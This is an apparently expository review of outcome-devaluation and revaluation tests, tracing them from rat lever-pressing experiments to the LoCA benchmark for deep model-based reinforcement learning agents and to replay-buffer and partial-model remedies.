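# Devaluation and Revaluation Tests for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents and Language Models

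## The devaluation test and the three kinds of learner it separates

A devaluation test shows whether an agent acts to get an outcome or merely repeats what earned a reward in the past. The experimenter trains an animal, a person or a computer program to obtain something, makes that thing worthless, and watches whether the agent keeps working for it. Two Cambridge psychologists published the standard version, with rats, in 1981. A revaluation test is the broader form, in which the outcome's value may rise or fall. Researchers now run these tests on deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They also run them on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, many of which are then trained further with reinforcement learning.

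Good performance under the training reward cannot show which kind of learner an agent is. A rat that presses a lever for food pellets may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because, after enough repetition, the sight of the lever triggers the movement without any thought of food. The rat presses briskly and gets fed in either case. Similarly, a program that always walks to the exit worth 10 points could be working out that this exit gives the most points, or it could have stored only "turn left here". Its score is the same either way, and further training on the same reward only makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

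The learners behave differently when the outcome loses its value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, give two conditions that an agent must meet before a change in an outcome's value should directly alter its action. The agent must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to judge the outcome by its present needs and use that judgement in deciding whether to act. An agent that fails either condition will act as before, at least until it learns otherwise from new experience.

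### The experiment with rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days; in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. They used lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. After several pairings of pellets with illness, the rats ate fewer pellets. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with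 an aversion to the free food.

During training, the rat can learn that pressing the lever produces a food pellet. The aversion phase must take place away from the lever, because a rat that pressed, ate and fell ill would learn that pressing leads to illness, and ordinary punishment would then explain any drop in pressing. Without the lever, the rat learns only that illness follows eating the pellet. To press less afterwards, it must combine this with what it learned in training, that pressing produces the pellet.

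The last phase, the extinction test, withholds the food for a similar reason. If presses still delivered pellets, even a rat that pressed purely from habit would soon taste the devalued food and slow down. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as healthy controls in an extinction test, so devaluation seemed to have no effect. When presses earned pellets again, the averse rats pressed less than the controls. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that these rats were acting for the pellet.

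Summaries of the 1981 experiments tend to leave out the second food, which the rats received free. Every rat fell ill and developed an aversion to one of the two foods, so general sickness or low mood cannot explain the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards, by letting the rats work for food again, that the two aversions were about equally strong. *A Theory of Actions and Habits (2019)* notes that other laboratories have since found the effect in monkeys and people.

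The length of training also affects the result. Rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training, but after long training they often keep pressing for it, which psychologists call a habit. The evidence for this shift in humans is much weaker. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by giving them more practice, and failed each time. Researchers still disagree about what a failure to adjust reveals about the mechanism behind it.

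A rat that keeps pressing might simply not have learned that the food is bad, so a failed test needs evidence that the devaluation worked. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that could choose between levers for saccharin and for cocaine mostly chose saccharin. Illness then cut their saccharin drinking from about 27 ml to about 4 ml, which shows that they had learned the aversion. They still pressed the saccharin lever in extinction as much as rats without the aversion.

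Even that kind of check can mislead, because devaluation may change one part of an animal's behaviour and not another. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Half the rats got lithium chloride, to make them sick, immediately after the sucrose session. The others got it six hours later, too late to link the sickness to the sucrose. In extinction the next day, the first group did less of the second action than the other group but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half of them tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats did less of the first action. It seems that a rat had to taste the sucrose again and find it disgusting before its new value could affect the first action. This is contested. Robert Rescorla,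 an American psychologist, found that rats adjusted their behaviour without a second tasting. Balleine and colleagues suspect that his apparatus made the measured action the last one before the food.

Older experiments made the outcome more valuable instead of less. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats wander through a maze for several days without food, and they improved little. Once he put food in the goal box, their errors dropped within a day or so to nearly the level of rats that had always found food there. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got the same result in 1930 with food that first appeared on the eleventh day, and Tolman argued that the rats had been building a map of the maze before there was any food in it. Psychologists call this latent learning. There was no extinction test, because the rats kept finding food as they ran the maze. The evidence for latent learning is how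 quickly they improved, since one or two rewarded runs are very few for learning a whole maze by trial and error.

### Three ways of storing what was learned

Reinforcement learning theory defines these differences exactly. An agent moves through states (a square in a maze, a screen in a game), and each state s carries a reward R(s). A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards under its policy, with rewards multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for each further step, so that distant rewards count for less. Agents differ in what they store to estimate V.

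A **model-free learner** stores values or a policy directly and has no record of which state follows which. It typically learns by temporal differences, correcting its estimate for state s whenever it moves from s to a next state n.

V(s) ← V(s) + η [R(s) + γV(n) − V(s)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the difference between the stored value and a slightly better-informed estimate made from the reward here plus the stored value of the next state. Q-learning, the standard version for choosing actions, stores a value for each pair of state and action and uses the value of the best action available in the next state. In both versions, the update changes stored values only for the state that the agent has just left.

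A **model-based learner** stores two things, a transition function T (where each action leads from each state) and the reward function R. When it has to choose, it calculates the values afresh, by running forward through the model or by solving the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max over actions a of Σ T(n | s, a) V(n), summed over next states n

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain why the difference matters after a change. If a door closes or one place loses its reward, one entry in the model changes and the rest remains usable. But a stored value sums up a long stretch of the future, so one local change can make many stored values wrong at once, and the agent must relearn each of them. The drawback of the model is the computation it requires. One sweep of value iteration, the standard planning method, takes a number of steps that grows with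 the square of the number of states.

The **successor representation**, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between these two. The agent stores a table M. Its entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s′ if it starts from s and follows its usual policy, with later visits discounted. It stores rewards separately. The value of a state then takes one multiplication per possible future state and a sum:

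V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* derives this formula by rearranging the ordinary definition of value: first count the expected visits to each state, then add up what the visits pay. The agent can learn M with the same kind of update as a model-free learner, with visits in place of rewards:

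M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + η [1(s = s′) + γM(n, s′) − M(s, s′)]

Here 1(s = s′) equals 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. If the policy stays fixed and T now stands for the matrix of one-step transitions under it, M equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I is the identity matrix. The table is thus a compressed form of the transitions in which the single steps are no longer visible. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting from the next state instead of the present one. This shifts the entries by a step, and their definition of value shifts with them.)

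Latent learning shows why it helps to store rewards separately. A model-free learner exploring an empty maze meets no reward, so its values all stay at zero and it learns little from days of wandering. A learner with the table M still learns where each place tends to lead, so when food appears, it only has to fill in the reward for that location.

### A worked example

A simple example task has six states and a discount factor of 1. The agent's only choice is whether to start in state 1 or state 2. State 1 always leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 always leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. The other states give no reward.

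After training, all three learners correctly choose state 1. The model-free learner here has a learning rate of 1 and starts with all values at zero. On its first run through 1, 3 and 5, only V(5) changes, to 10, because the agent had already left 1 and 3 before it met the reward. The value then moves back one state per run, so V(3) reaches 10 on the second run and V(1) on the third. The same process on the other path ends with V(2) = 1. The model-based learner has stored the links 1→3→5 and 2→4→6 and the two rewards, and it calculates 10 and 1 from them. The successor learner has stored a row for state 1 with a 1 under states 1, 3 and 5, and a row for state 2 with a 1 under 2, 4 and 6. Its sums also come to 10 and 1.

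The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives 10, which makes state 2 the better start. The agent retrains starting only from states 3 and 4.

The model-free learner learns that V(5) and V(3) are now 1 and that V(6) and V(4) are now 10. Because retraining starts from states 3 and 4, it does not update the values of states 1 and 2, however long it continues. V(1) stays at 10 and V(2) at 1, so the learner wrongly chooses state 1. The model-based learner replaces two entries in its reward function, traces 1→3→5 to a reward of 1 and 2→4→6 to a reward of 10, and chooses state 2. The successor learner replaces the same two rewards. Its rows for states 1 and 2 still correctly point to states 5 and 6, so V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, and it also chooses state 2.

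Another test starts from the same original training but swaps the transitions instead, so state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The rewards stay at 10 in state 5 and 1 in state 6. State 2 is again the better start, since it now leads through 4 to 5.

The model-free learner behaves as before. V(3) falls to 1 and V(4) rises to 10, but V(1) and V(2) do not change, so it chooses state 1. The model-based learner has corrected two links, so it traces 1→3→6 and 2→4→5, gets values of 1 and 10, and chooses state 2. The successor learner has corrected its rows for states 3 and 4, where its retraining started, but its row for state 1 is unchanged and still predicts a visit to state 5. The sum gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1, so it chooses state 1. Its estimates are now inconsistent, because it values state 3 at 1 but values state 1, which leads only to state 3, at 10.

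| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 (wrong) | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 (right) | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 (right) | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 (right) |

Only the model-free learner fails the reward swap, called reward revaluation. An agent can pass it without planning step by step, since a table of expected visits is enough. Separating that table from a full model requires the transition swap, or transition revaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast for animals, noting that a successor representation can respond quickly in simple devaluation experiments but only slowly when actions begin to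 have new consequences.

The demonstration works only if the agent stays out of states 1 and 2 until the test. If the model-free learner takes a single step from 1 to 3 after the reward swap, its prediction error is 0 + 1 − 10 = −9. With a learning rate of 1, that step corrects its value for state 1 immediately, even though the step gives no reward.

### What people did

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on almost exactly this example. In their first experiment, each participant played twenty short games, each with six pictures arranged in two sequences of three. Each sequence ended in a reward. Participants watched the sequences passively, then rated which of the two starting pictures led to more reward. In the relearning phase, the sequences began from the middle pictures. The experimenters swapped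 the rewards in eight games, swapped the links between the middle and final pictures in another eight, and changed nothing in the remaining four. Participants then rated the starting pictures again, and the experimenters measured how far each rating had moved towards the starting picture that now led to more reward.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning. The table above gives more specific predictions. Pure model-free learners should not change their behavior in either condition, pure model-based learners should change it equally in both, and pure successor learners should change it only when the rewards change.

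The 58 people in the analysis matched none of these. Their ratings changed far more after either swap than in the unchanged games, where the average change was close to zero. The ratings changed more when the rewards were swapped than when the links were (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), though judging by the test statistics, this difference was much smaller than the change either swap produced by itself. People also took longer to answer after the links were swapped.

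In the second experiment, participants recruited online made choices instead of watching. They steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. A choice in the first room led to one of two middle rooms, and a choice there led to a final room with a reward. During relearning they never went back to the first room, and the test was a single choice made from it. Of the 115 participants, 27 were excluded because they had not learned the original task. The rest again switched successfully more often when the rewards had changed than when the links between rooms had. In the regression, the odds of a successful switch were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change.

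The experiment also tested a simpler explanation, that people run a full model but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. In one condition, Momennejad and colleagues placed a large new reward in a final room so that the best door out of one of the middle rooms changed. Only a reward had changed, so a model-based learner that is good at learning rewards should have had no trouble. A successor learner should fail, because its table counts visits under the old policy, which did not lead to that final room. People did about as badly as with changed links, and worse than with an ordinary reward swap. That is decent evidence against the simpler explanation, though later researchers still take it seriously enough to simulate. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes, among the alternative models it tests, a model-based learner with a learning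 rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. The condition also shows a limit of the successor representation that is not visible in the six-state example. The successor representation handles a new reward only as long as the best way onward from each state along the route stays the same.

Of the models that Momennejad and colleagues compared, only a weighted mixture of a model-based and a successor learner fitted the results. They treat the mixture as a stand-in for something more complicated. A brain that replays remembered sequences during a pause could retrain its table of expected visits without new experience. Partial replay would produce much the same incomplete adjustment to changed links, so the ratings cannot be used to distinguish replay from a mixture.

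### Carrying the test over to artificial agents

Feeding a rat until it is full makes food worth less to it. An artificial agent usually has no internal state like hunger, and the experimenter sets the value of its outcomes as a number. The agent therefore has to receive any change in value as information, which the experimenter can deliver in three main ways.

The experimenter can keep training the agent with the new reward, but only near the place where the reward changed, so that the agent learns of the change through updates to its network's weights. LoCA (Local Change Adaptation), a test for deep reinforcement learning agents, uses this method, which scales up the six-state example. Alternatively, the weights stay fixed and the agent meets the new reward in its recent experience, which it carries in a memory or, for a language model, in its input text. Researchers call this in-context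 learning. Or the experimenter can tell the agent in a sentence that the outcome now brings a different reward. This last method has a precedent in psychology, though it sounds far removed from the rat experiments. De Wit and colleagues describe "instructed devaluation", in which experimenters tell people that one of the outcomes is no longer desirable, for instance because a currency has lost its value.

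All three routes need a comparison with an agent for which nothing changed. This is easier with software than with rats, because an experimenter can copy a trained program exactly and give the copy the same treatment without the change. With weight updates, the copy should get the same amount of extra training from the same starting states under the old reward. States share weights in a neural network, so training on state 3 can shift the estimate for state 1 for reasons unrelated to the new reward. With experience in context, the copy needs an equally long history that shows the old reward. With a written statement, it needs a sentence of similar length and wording that doesn't change the values, because a longer or differently worded prompt can by itself change a language model's answer. In the human experiment, the unchanged games served as the control.

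Withholding the reward during the test, as psychologists do, may not be enough to prevent learning. As the arithmetic above showed, a model-free learner can correct its first choice by taking one unrewarded step into a state that it has already revalued. If the weights can still change, the experimenter should freeze them or count only the first choice. Freezing the weights does not stop an agent from learning in context, because that learning happens in its memory or input. For such an agent, the experimenter has to hide the rewards during the test and start every test choice from the same saved history. If the change is given in writing, each choice needs a fresh conversation, with no comment on the answer.

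A devaluation test should also check whether the agent learned the outcome's new value. In the six-state example, one could offer the retrained agent a choice between states 3 and 4. Momennejad and colleagues similarly asked people, after every five pictures, which middle picture they preferred. The same probe works for an agent that learns in context. In the shock-avoidance experiments of de Wit and colleagues, the experimenters disconnected one of two electrodes, and participants rated afterwards how sure they had been that the matching signal no longer meant a shock. One can ask a language model directly what the outcome is now worth. It is safer to ask a separate copy, or to ask after the choice, because a question about the new value may be enough to make the model use it.

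If the agent gives the wrong answer, its choice is weak evidence about habit, because it may never have taken in the change. If it answers correctly but still chooses by the old reward, it resembles the rats that kept pressing for saccharin after losing their taste for it. Choosing by the old reward after receiving information that it changed is cached behaviour.

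## Local reward changes as a test of deep reinforcement learning agents

LoCA turns the six-state example into a test for agents that face thousands of states or see only images. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) proposed it because researchers mostly judged model-based agents by how fast they learned a single task. Speed is poor evidence that an agent plans with a model, because an agent can also learn a task fast by exploring well or by having a network that picks out the useful features of its input.

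### Two goals and a one-way zone

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4, T2 gives a reward of 2, and nothing else gives any reward. A small zone around T1 has a one-way border, so an agent that enters the zone can't leave it before the episode ends.

In Phase 1, the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment until it reliably heads for T1. In Phase 2, the experimenter lowers the reward at T1 to 1, leaves T2 at 2, and starts every training episode inside the zone. The agent cannot leave the zone, so it sees neither T2 nor the ground in between, and its only signal of the change is the smaller reward at T1. For the test, the experimenter stops all learning, places the agent outside the zone, and records where it goes, which should now be T2.

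Van Seijen and colleagues first ran the test in a 25 by 4 grid with a discount factor of 0.97. From a square 16 moves from T1 and 8 moves from T2, the agent discounts T1's reward 15 times and T2's reward 7 times, because the reward comes on the last move.

| | Value of going to T1 | Value of going to T2 | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 × 0.97¹⁵ = 2.53 | 2 × 0.97⁷ = 1.62 | T1 |
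| After the change | 1 × 0.97¹⁵ = 0.63 | 2 × 0.97⁷ = 1.62 | T2 |

Before the change, T1 is the better goal although it is twice as far away. At this discount, a reward loses half its value over about 23 moves. The agent should therefore prefer T1 before the change and T2 afterwards, unless the preferred goal is at least 23 moves farther away than the other. Very few squares in such a small grid meet either condition, so changing one reward in one corner reverses the correct direction of travel almost everywhere else.

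A model-free learner should fail in Phase 2, as it did after the six-state reward swap, because it does not revisit the squares outside the zone. A learner with a successor representation passed the reward swap but should also fail here, because in LoCA the best action changes in nearly every square.

Unlike the animal protocol, LoCA lowers the reward at T1 to a quarter of its old value instead of to nothing, but the reward only needs to fall below the one at T2. Freezing the agent during evaluation serves the same purpose as the extinction test. LoCA also lacks the animal protocol's control group, which here would be a copy of the agent that trains inside the zone while the reward at T1 is still 4, and this omission is a problem for neural networks.

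### LoCA regret

In the original version, training continues after Phase 2. Phase 3 trains the agent on the changed task from all over the environment, and van Seijen and colleagues measured how much of this training it needed before it went to T2. They paused at regular intervals, started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2 for a number of episodes, and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit (40 moves in the grid). The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

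LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ, summed over the evaluations i = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If Δ is 500 and the agent reaches T2 in none of the episodes at the first evaluation, half at the second, and all from the third on, its regret is (1 + 0.5) × 500 = 750 steps. Its regret is zero only if it reaches T2 in every episode from the first evaluation on, before it has learned anything in Phase 3.

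In the grid, van Seijen and colleagues compared two model-free methods with two model-based ones. The model-free methods were Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), which learns faster because it updates the values of the states along its recent path, not just the last one. The model-based methods stored the same kind of model, but one planned fully, running value iteration at every step, while the other updated only the value of its current state. The table gives regrets in thousands of training steps, averaged over ten runs. The middle column is for learners that started on the changed task, without Phases 1 and 2.

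| Learner in the grid | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, learning its model at a tenth of the rate | 78.79 | 0 |
| Model with one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| The same, with ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |

The slow model-based learner shows why learning speed, the usual measure, is misleading. It did much worse than Sarsa(λ) when learning from scratch, but needed no retraining after the local change. The last two rows show that a model is not enough if the agent plans poorly with it.

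Another experiment in the grid varied how far ahead the model predicts. A one-step model predicts what follows an action, while a five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps later, which also depends on the four actions in between. The agent learned the five-step predictions while it was heading for T1, so they reflect its old policy. When learning from scratch, the five-step model had lower regret than the one-step model (34,510 steps against 42,980), but its LoCA regret was much higher (34,770 against 1,680).

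Van Seijen and colleagues then used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They made the hilltop T1 and put T2 at the bottom of the valley, where the cart reaches T2 only if it is nearly at rest. Near the top, every action pushes the cart to the right, so it cannot avoid T1.

The researchers also tested MuZero, a program that had set records on Atari video games, on Mountain Car. MuZero learns a model of rewards and of its own hidden states, searches ahead in that model before each move, and uses a value network to estimate what lies beyond the end of the search. Its LoCA regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 steps over six settings, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). When both agents learned the task from scratch, Sarsa(λ) had done better than MuZero in five of those six settings, so MuZero carried over something useful from Phases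 1 and 2. Its regret was still well above zero, even though the task is simple, and doubling the amount of search made little difference. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, never learned the original task, so the researchers could not measure its regret. Trips in Mountain Car take 80 to 120 steps, compared with about 10 to 15 in the tasks with rare rewards that PlaNet had solved before.

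Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that MuZero, like the five-step model, had parts tied to the old policy. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) gave a more specific explanation in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. MuZero stores its past episodes, along with the value its search computed for each state at the time. It trains its value network towards the sum of the next few recorded rewards and the stored value of the state that follows. In Phase 2 the agent never visits the states outside the zone, so their stored values don't change, and replaying the old episodes trains the network towards the old values again. The search cannot correct this because it looks only a few steps ahead (five on Atari, by their account). This explanation fits the way MuZero works, but neither group tested it by changing the suspected part and running LoCA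 again.

### Why the test became simpler

Wan and colleagues found several faults in the original version. The regret depends on choices that have little to do with the agent, such as the exact starting area for evaluations and the time limit. In an environment with random events, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong terminal, so it cannot achieve zero regret. Their main objection was that the agent encounters the whole environment again in Phase 3, which allows any reinforcement learner to adapt. How fast it adapts depends on exploration and the features its network has learned, as well as on its model. If they are right, a regret of zero is informative, but MuZero's regret of 2,240 against Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 is not good evidence that MuZero planned better.

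Their version classifies agents instead of computing the regret. The experimenter evaluates the agent throughout training, normally from starting points across the whole environment, and compares its average return with that of the best policy. An agent that comes close to the best return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2 is classified as adaptive. One that does so only in Phase 1 is classified as non-adaptive, and one that fails in Phase 1 is not classified. Phase 3 becomes optional, but it can show whether a failed agent was able to learn the changed task at all.

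They first tried this on the grid, where each move now had a 25 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Three model-based learners did about equally well in Phase 1, but only one passed in Phase 2. It had a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. The same learner failed when it updated only the state it was in, and so did a learner with a two-step model. Sarsa(λ) also failed, but it earned more in Phase 2 than the two model-based learners that failed, because it still went to T1 and collected 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

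A simplified grid without random moves shows how this pacing can arise. Suppose the zone begins three moves from T1. After Phase 2, the learner that updates only its current state has corrected the value of the square at the zone's edge to 0.97² = 0.94. The squares outside the zone keep their old values, which are 4 × 0.97³ = 3.65 at four moves from T1, 3.54 at five moves and 3.43 at six. At four moves, the square ahead is valued at 0.94 and the square behind at 3.54, so the agent steps back. At five moves, the square ahead is valued at 3.65 and the square behind at 3.43, so it steps forward. A low score in LoCA therefore does not show that an agent is still pursuing the old reward. Among the learners that failed in the grid, only Sarsa(λ) kept choosing by the old reward, and it had the best score.

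Wan and colleagues next tested two deep agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on Reacher, in which the agent sees the scene only as a small image and moves a two-part arm until its tip touches a target. They put two targets in opposite corners and a one-way zone around one of them. PlaNet chooses each action by trying out thousands of action sequences in its model, while DreamerV2 trains a separate policy network on sequences generated by its model. Both learned to go to the better target in Phase 1 but failed in Phase 2, over five runs each and with the best settings the researchers could find. PlaNet has no stored values that could become outdated, and its planning had worked in Phase 1, so its failure had to come from its model.

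### Why replay gets in the way

Deep agents usually train on random batches drawn from a replay buffer, which stores past experiences. Without it, an agent would train only on its latest experience, which comes from one small region of the environment, and its predictions for other regions would drift uncorrected. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When the buffer is full, it usually drops its oldest sample, regardless of which region the sample came from.

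A large buffer keeps the agent from learning the new reward. At the start of Phase 2 it holds many samples in which reaching T1 paid 4, and the new samples, in which T1 pays 1, arrive alongside them. A network that minimises the squared error settles on the average. If a share p of the T1 samples is old, it predicts

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Leaving distance aside, T1 looks worse than T2 only once the predicted reward at T1 falls below 2, which requires less than a third of the T1 samples to be old. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) plots the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted at the end of Phase 2 with a large buffer. The prediction at T1 was about 2.5, the value an even mix of old and new samples would give.

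Using a small buffer, or emptying the buffer, removes the old T1 samples but also all the others. The buffer soon holds only samples from inside the zone, so no training example keeps the prediction for T2 at 2. In the same plots, DreamerV2 with a small buffer correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but no longer predicted the reward at T2. Wan and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they emptied the buffer at the start of Phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement.

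The reward plots show whether the agent learned the outcome's new value. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 only half learned that T1 had lost its value. With a small buffer, it learned T1's new value, but its reward estimates no longer showed T2 as better. Neither result closely resembles the behavior of the rats that rejected saccharin but kept pressing for it. The small-buffer failure also shows why the missing control group would have been useful. A copy trained in the zone with T1 still at 4 would probably have forgotten T2's value too, but its score would not have revealed this, because going to T1 would still have been correct.

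On one task, an intermediate buffer size solved the problem only for a while. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested deep Dyna-Q, a simpler agent that trains its values on predictions from a learned model, in an 8 by 8 grid that it saw as an image. With the two largest buffers, the agent came close to the best return early in Phase 2 and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the removal of Phase 1 samples, but this cannot fully explain it, because the larger buffer had room for all 1.8 million samples and removed none. By the end, only 300,000 of those samples, a sixth, came from Phase 1. Random batches would have contained fewer and fewer samples from outside the zone, which may have been enough for the network to forget.

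Wan and colleagues found one agent that passed without such a buffer for its model, a modified version of an older method called linear Dyna, which they tested on Mountain Car. It describes each state by a few active features out of a large set, so learning about one state affects the predictions for only a few similar states, and the agent forgets little. The unmodified method failed because it planned from made-up feature combinations that matched no real state. The modified version planned from states the agent had visited, and it adapted even when half of its actions had random effects. When the researchers replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent failed. In the best run, its prediction for T2 was fading by the end of Phase 2 and disappeared with more training.

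### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues designed a buffer called LoFo, for local forgetting, that removes old samples only from the neighbourhood of new ones. New experience near T1 replaces old experience near T1, and samples from around T2 stay.

The agent needs a measure of which states are near each other, and distance between raw images would be a poor one. So it first wanders at random, for 100,000 steps in Mountain Car, and trains a network f that turns each state s into a short list of numbers. Training pulls together states that follow one another and pushes apart states picked at random, by minimising

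Σ [ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)² ]

Here s′ is one action away from s, the inner sum runs over randomly chosen states s̄, and β is a positive constant that sets how far apart those should be. After this stage the network f stays fixed. Whenever the agent has a new experience, which starts in state s, the buffer works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between f(s) and the stored f-value of every sample in the buffer.
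2. Collect the samples closer than a threshold, D_local.
3. If there are at least N_local of them, delete the oldest.
4. Add the new sample.

The agent then trains its model on random batches from this buffer, as before. In Mountain Car, the best setting for N_local was 1, so one new visit to a spot replaced its old record. In the small grid, D_local was small enough to distinguish all 256 states, and with N_local at 100 the buffer held 100 samples of each. A hundred new visits to a state beside T1 replace its old rewards, while the 100 samples of each state beside T2 remain. Because every state has the same number of samples, a long stay in the zone cannot displace samples from the rest of the environment.

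With this buffer, deep Dyna-Q came close to the best return in Phase 2 on both tasks, averaged over ten runs. With ordinary buffers, it did so only temporarily, and only in the small grid. The new buffer also needed far less storage, about 30,000 samples in Mountain Car against 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer, and 25,600 in the grid against 1.8 million. A hand-made distance based on the cart's position and speed worked about as well as the learned one. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a random selection of everything the agent has seen, failed in Mountain Car because it retains old T1 rewards and fills up with samples from the zone.

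PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on whole sequences of experience, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. The researchers therefore kept two stores, one of complete sequences and one of individual states, and applied the local rule to the states. When the rule removed a state, the agent kept the sequence but blanked the reward recorded for that state, and it trained on sequences that began from the remaining states. Both agents then passed the test on Reacher. DreamerV2 also passed on a harder version in which the targets change position in every episode. Its predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, as it should.

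Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues believed this was the first time that deep model-based agents had adapted in this way. The result supports their diagnosis, because they changed only what the model learned from and left the planning methods alone. However, they tested fairly easy cases, in which random wandering was enough to see the whole environment. In Reacher, the targets were only about 25 actions away on average. The method also compares each new sample with every stored one, and it relies on distances measured at the start, although two neighbouring states may end up far apart if a path closes. It also blanks old rewards while keeping old sequences, which suits a world in which only rewards change.

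### Splitting the model by region

As a different remedy, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the agent several models, each covering one part of the environment, so that relearning one part would not change the models of the other parts.

The agent decides on the parts by reward. After some random exploration it trains a network that places states with similar rewards close together, and then sorts them into clusters. In LoCA it consistently found three, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. Each cluster gets its own buffer and its own model. The agent also trains a classifier to recognise unfamiliar rewards, using invented reward values as examples of what it has not seen before. When T1 first pays 1, the following happens:

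1. The classifier flags the reward as unfamiliar.
2. The agent finds the cluster that the state belongs to.
3. It empties that cluster's buffer, which removes all the old T1 rewards at once.
4. It retrains only that cluster's model on the new samples.
5. It updates its values with predictions from all three models, in equal amounts.

Using equal amounts in the last step addresses the crowding problem in large buffers, because predictions about T2 keep their share of the training no matter how long the agent stays near T1.

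Three full models took about three times as much memory and computing time as one. Alver and colleagues therefore built a more efficient version with a single buffer, in which a separate list tracks each cluster's samples, and a single network with three output branches for reward. After a change, the agent freezes the whole network except the branch that needs correcting. This version used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

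Both versions passed LoCA with deep Dyna-Q in Mountain Car and the small grid, and the one that uses fewer resources also passed with PlaNet and Dreamer on Reacher. Agents with the local-forgetting buffer also passed but recovered much more slowly, and ordinary agents failed. Alver and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of figures. The number of runs is unclear because the captions give 20 for deep Dyna-Q and 10 for the others, but the appendix lists 5.

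Two variants, LoCA1 and LoCA2, make the test harder. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward, so the reward at T1 is around 4 before the change and around 1 after it, the reward at T2 is around 2, and the reward in all other states is around 0. LoCA2 has the same noise and makes the zone around T1 slippery in Phase 2, so that actions there go wrong with a probability of 0.2. The ranking of the agents stayed much the same in both variants.

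The noise is a fair challenge to an agent that has to notice unfamiliar rewards. The slippery zone tests less than it might seem to, because T1 now gives less reward and an agent outside the zone should go to T2 whether or not the zone is slippery. The version that uses less compute could not have learned about the slipping, since it freezes the part of its network that predicts the next state. Passing LoCA2 therefore shows that the agent still responded correctly to a change in reward when transitions also changed. It is not evidence of transition revaluation, which would require the agent to choose a different route because the links between states had changed.

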